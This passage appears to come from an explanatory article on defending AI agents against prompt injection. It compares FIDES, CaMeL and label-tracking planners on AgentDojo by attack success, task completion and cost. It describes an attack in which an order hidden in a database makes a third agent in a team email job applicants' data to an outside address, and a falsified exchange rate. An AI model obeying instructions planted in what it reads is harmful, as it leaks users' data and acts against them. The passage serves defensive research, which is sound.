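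Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attackers' instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off and never with the rules on. The protection was expensive, as the share of tasks completed without any attack shows:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | FIDES with its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
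| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Some tasks failed because of the model's limitations, and the travel figure rose to 68% with o1, a stronger model. Others failed by design, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill from a supplier's invoice, and this is the behavior an attacker would want.

Real products ask a person to approve risky actions, but the ordinary agent in the test did not, so the comparison is a little unfair to FIDES. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted those approvals in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Tracking labels alone cut the number needed by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed, because the agent had to ask only when an action broke a rule. Their own agent, which takes the rules into account when planning,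 cut it by a further factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. It can also ask the user to approve a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions, but then has to read it carefully enough to notice any job an attacker has added.

CaMeL has similar drawbacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it with teams of agents and five models. On a set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so the drop may shrink as models improve.

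Their main finding was that the record of where text came from can be lost when one agent writes to another. They asked a team of agents, each running CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and hid in the database an order to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database ignored the order, and so did the coordinating agent, which put the summary into its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request, including the hidden order, as coming from its user, and sent the email. The record is lost in much the same way when an agent summarises a web page into its own memory.

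Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by making agents pass instructions and data separately, with the labels attached. Their attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. The separate channels lowered completion of the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL or the separate channels, though other attackers might do better against it.

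None of these systems ensures that the exchange rate is correct. If the page gives 1.80 dollars to the euro when the true rate is 1.08, CaMeL's program will extract 1.80 and use it, because the plan called for a number from that page. Costa and colleagues likewise did not count attacks that only alter the text of a result. A stricter rule could block any amount that depends on untrusted data, but it would also block amounts calculated from the correct rate. The firm could label the central bank's site as trusted, but then a typing error there would go into the accounts. Comparing the rate with yesterday's, or with a second independent source, would catch the error without any record of origin.
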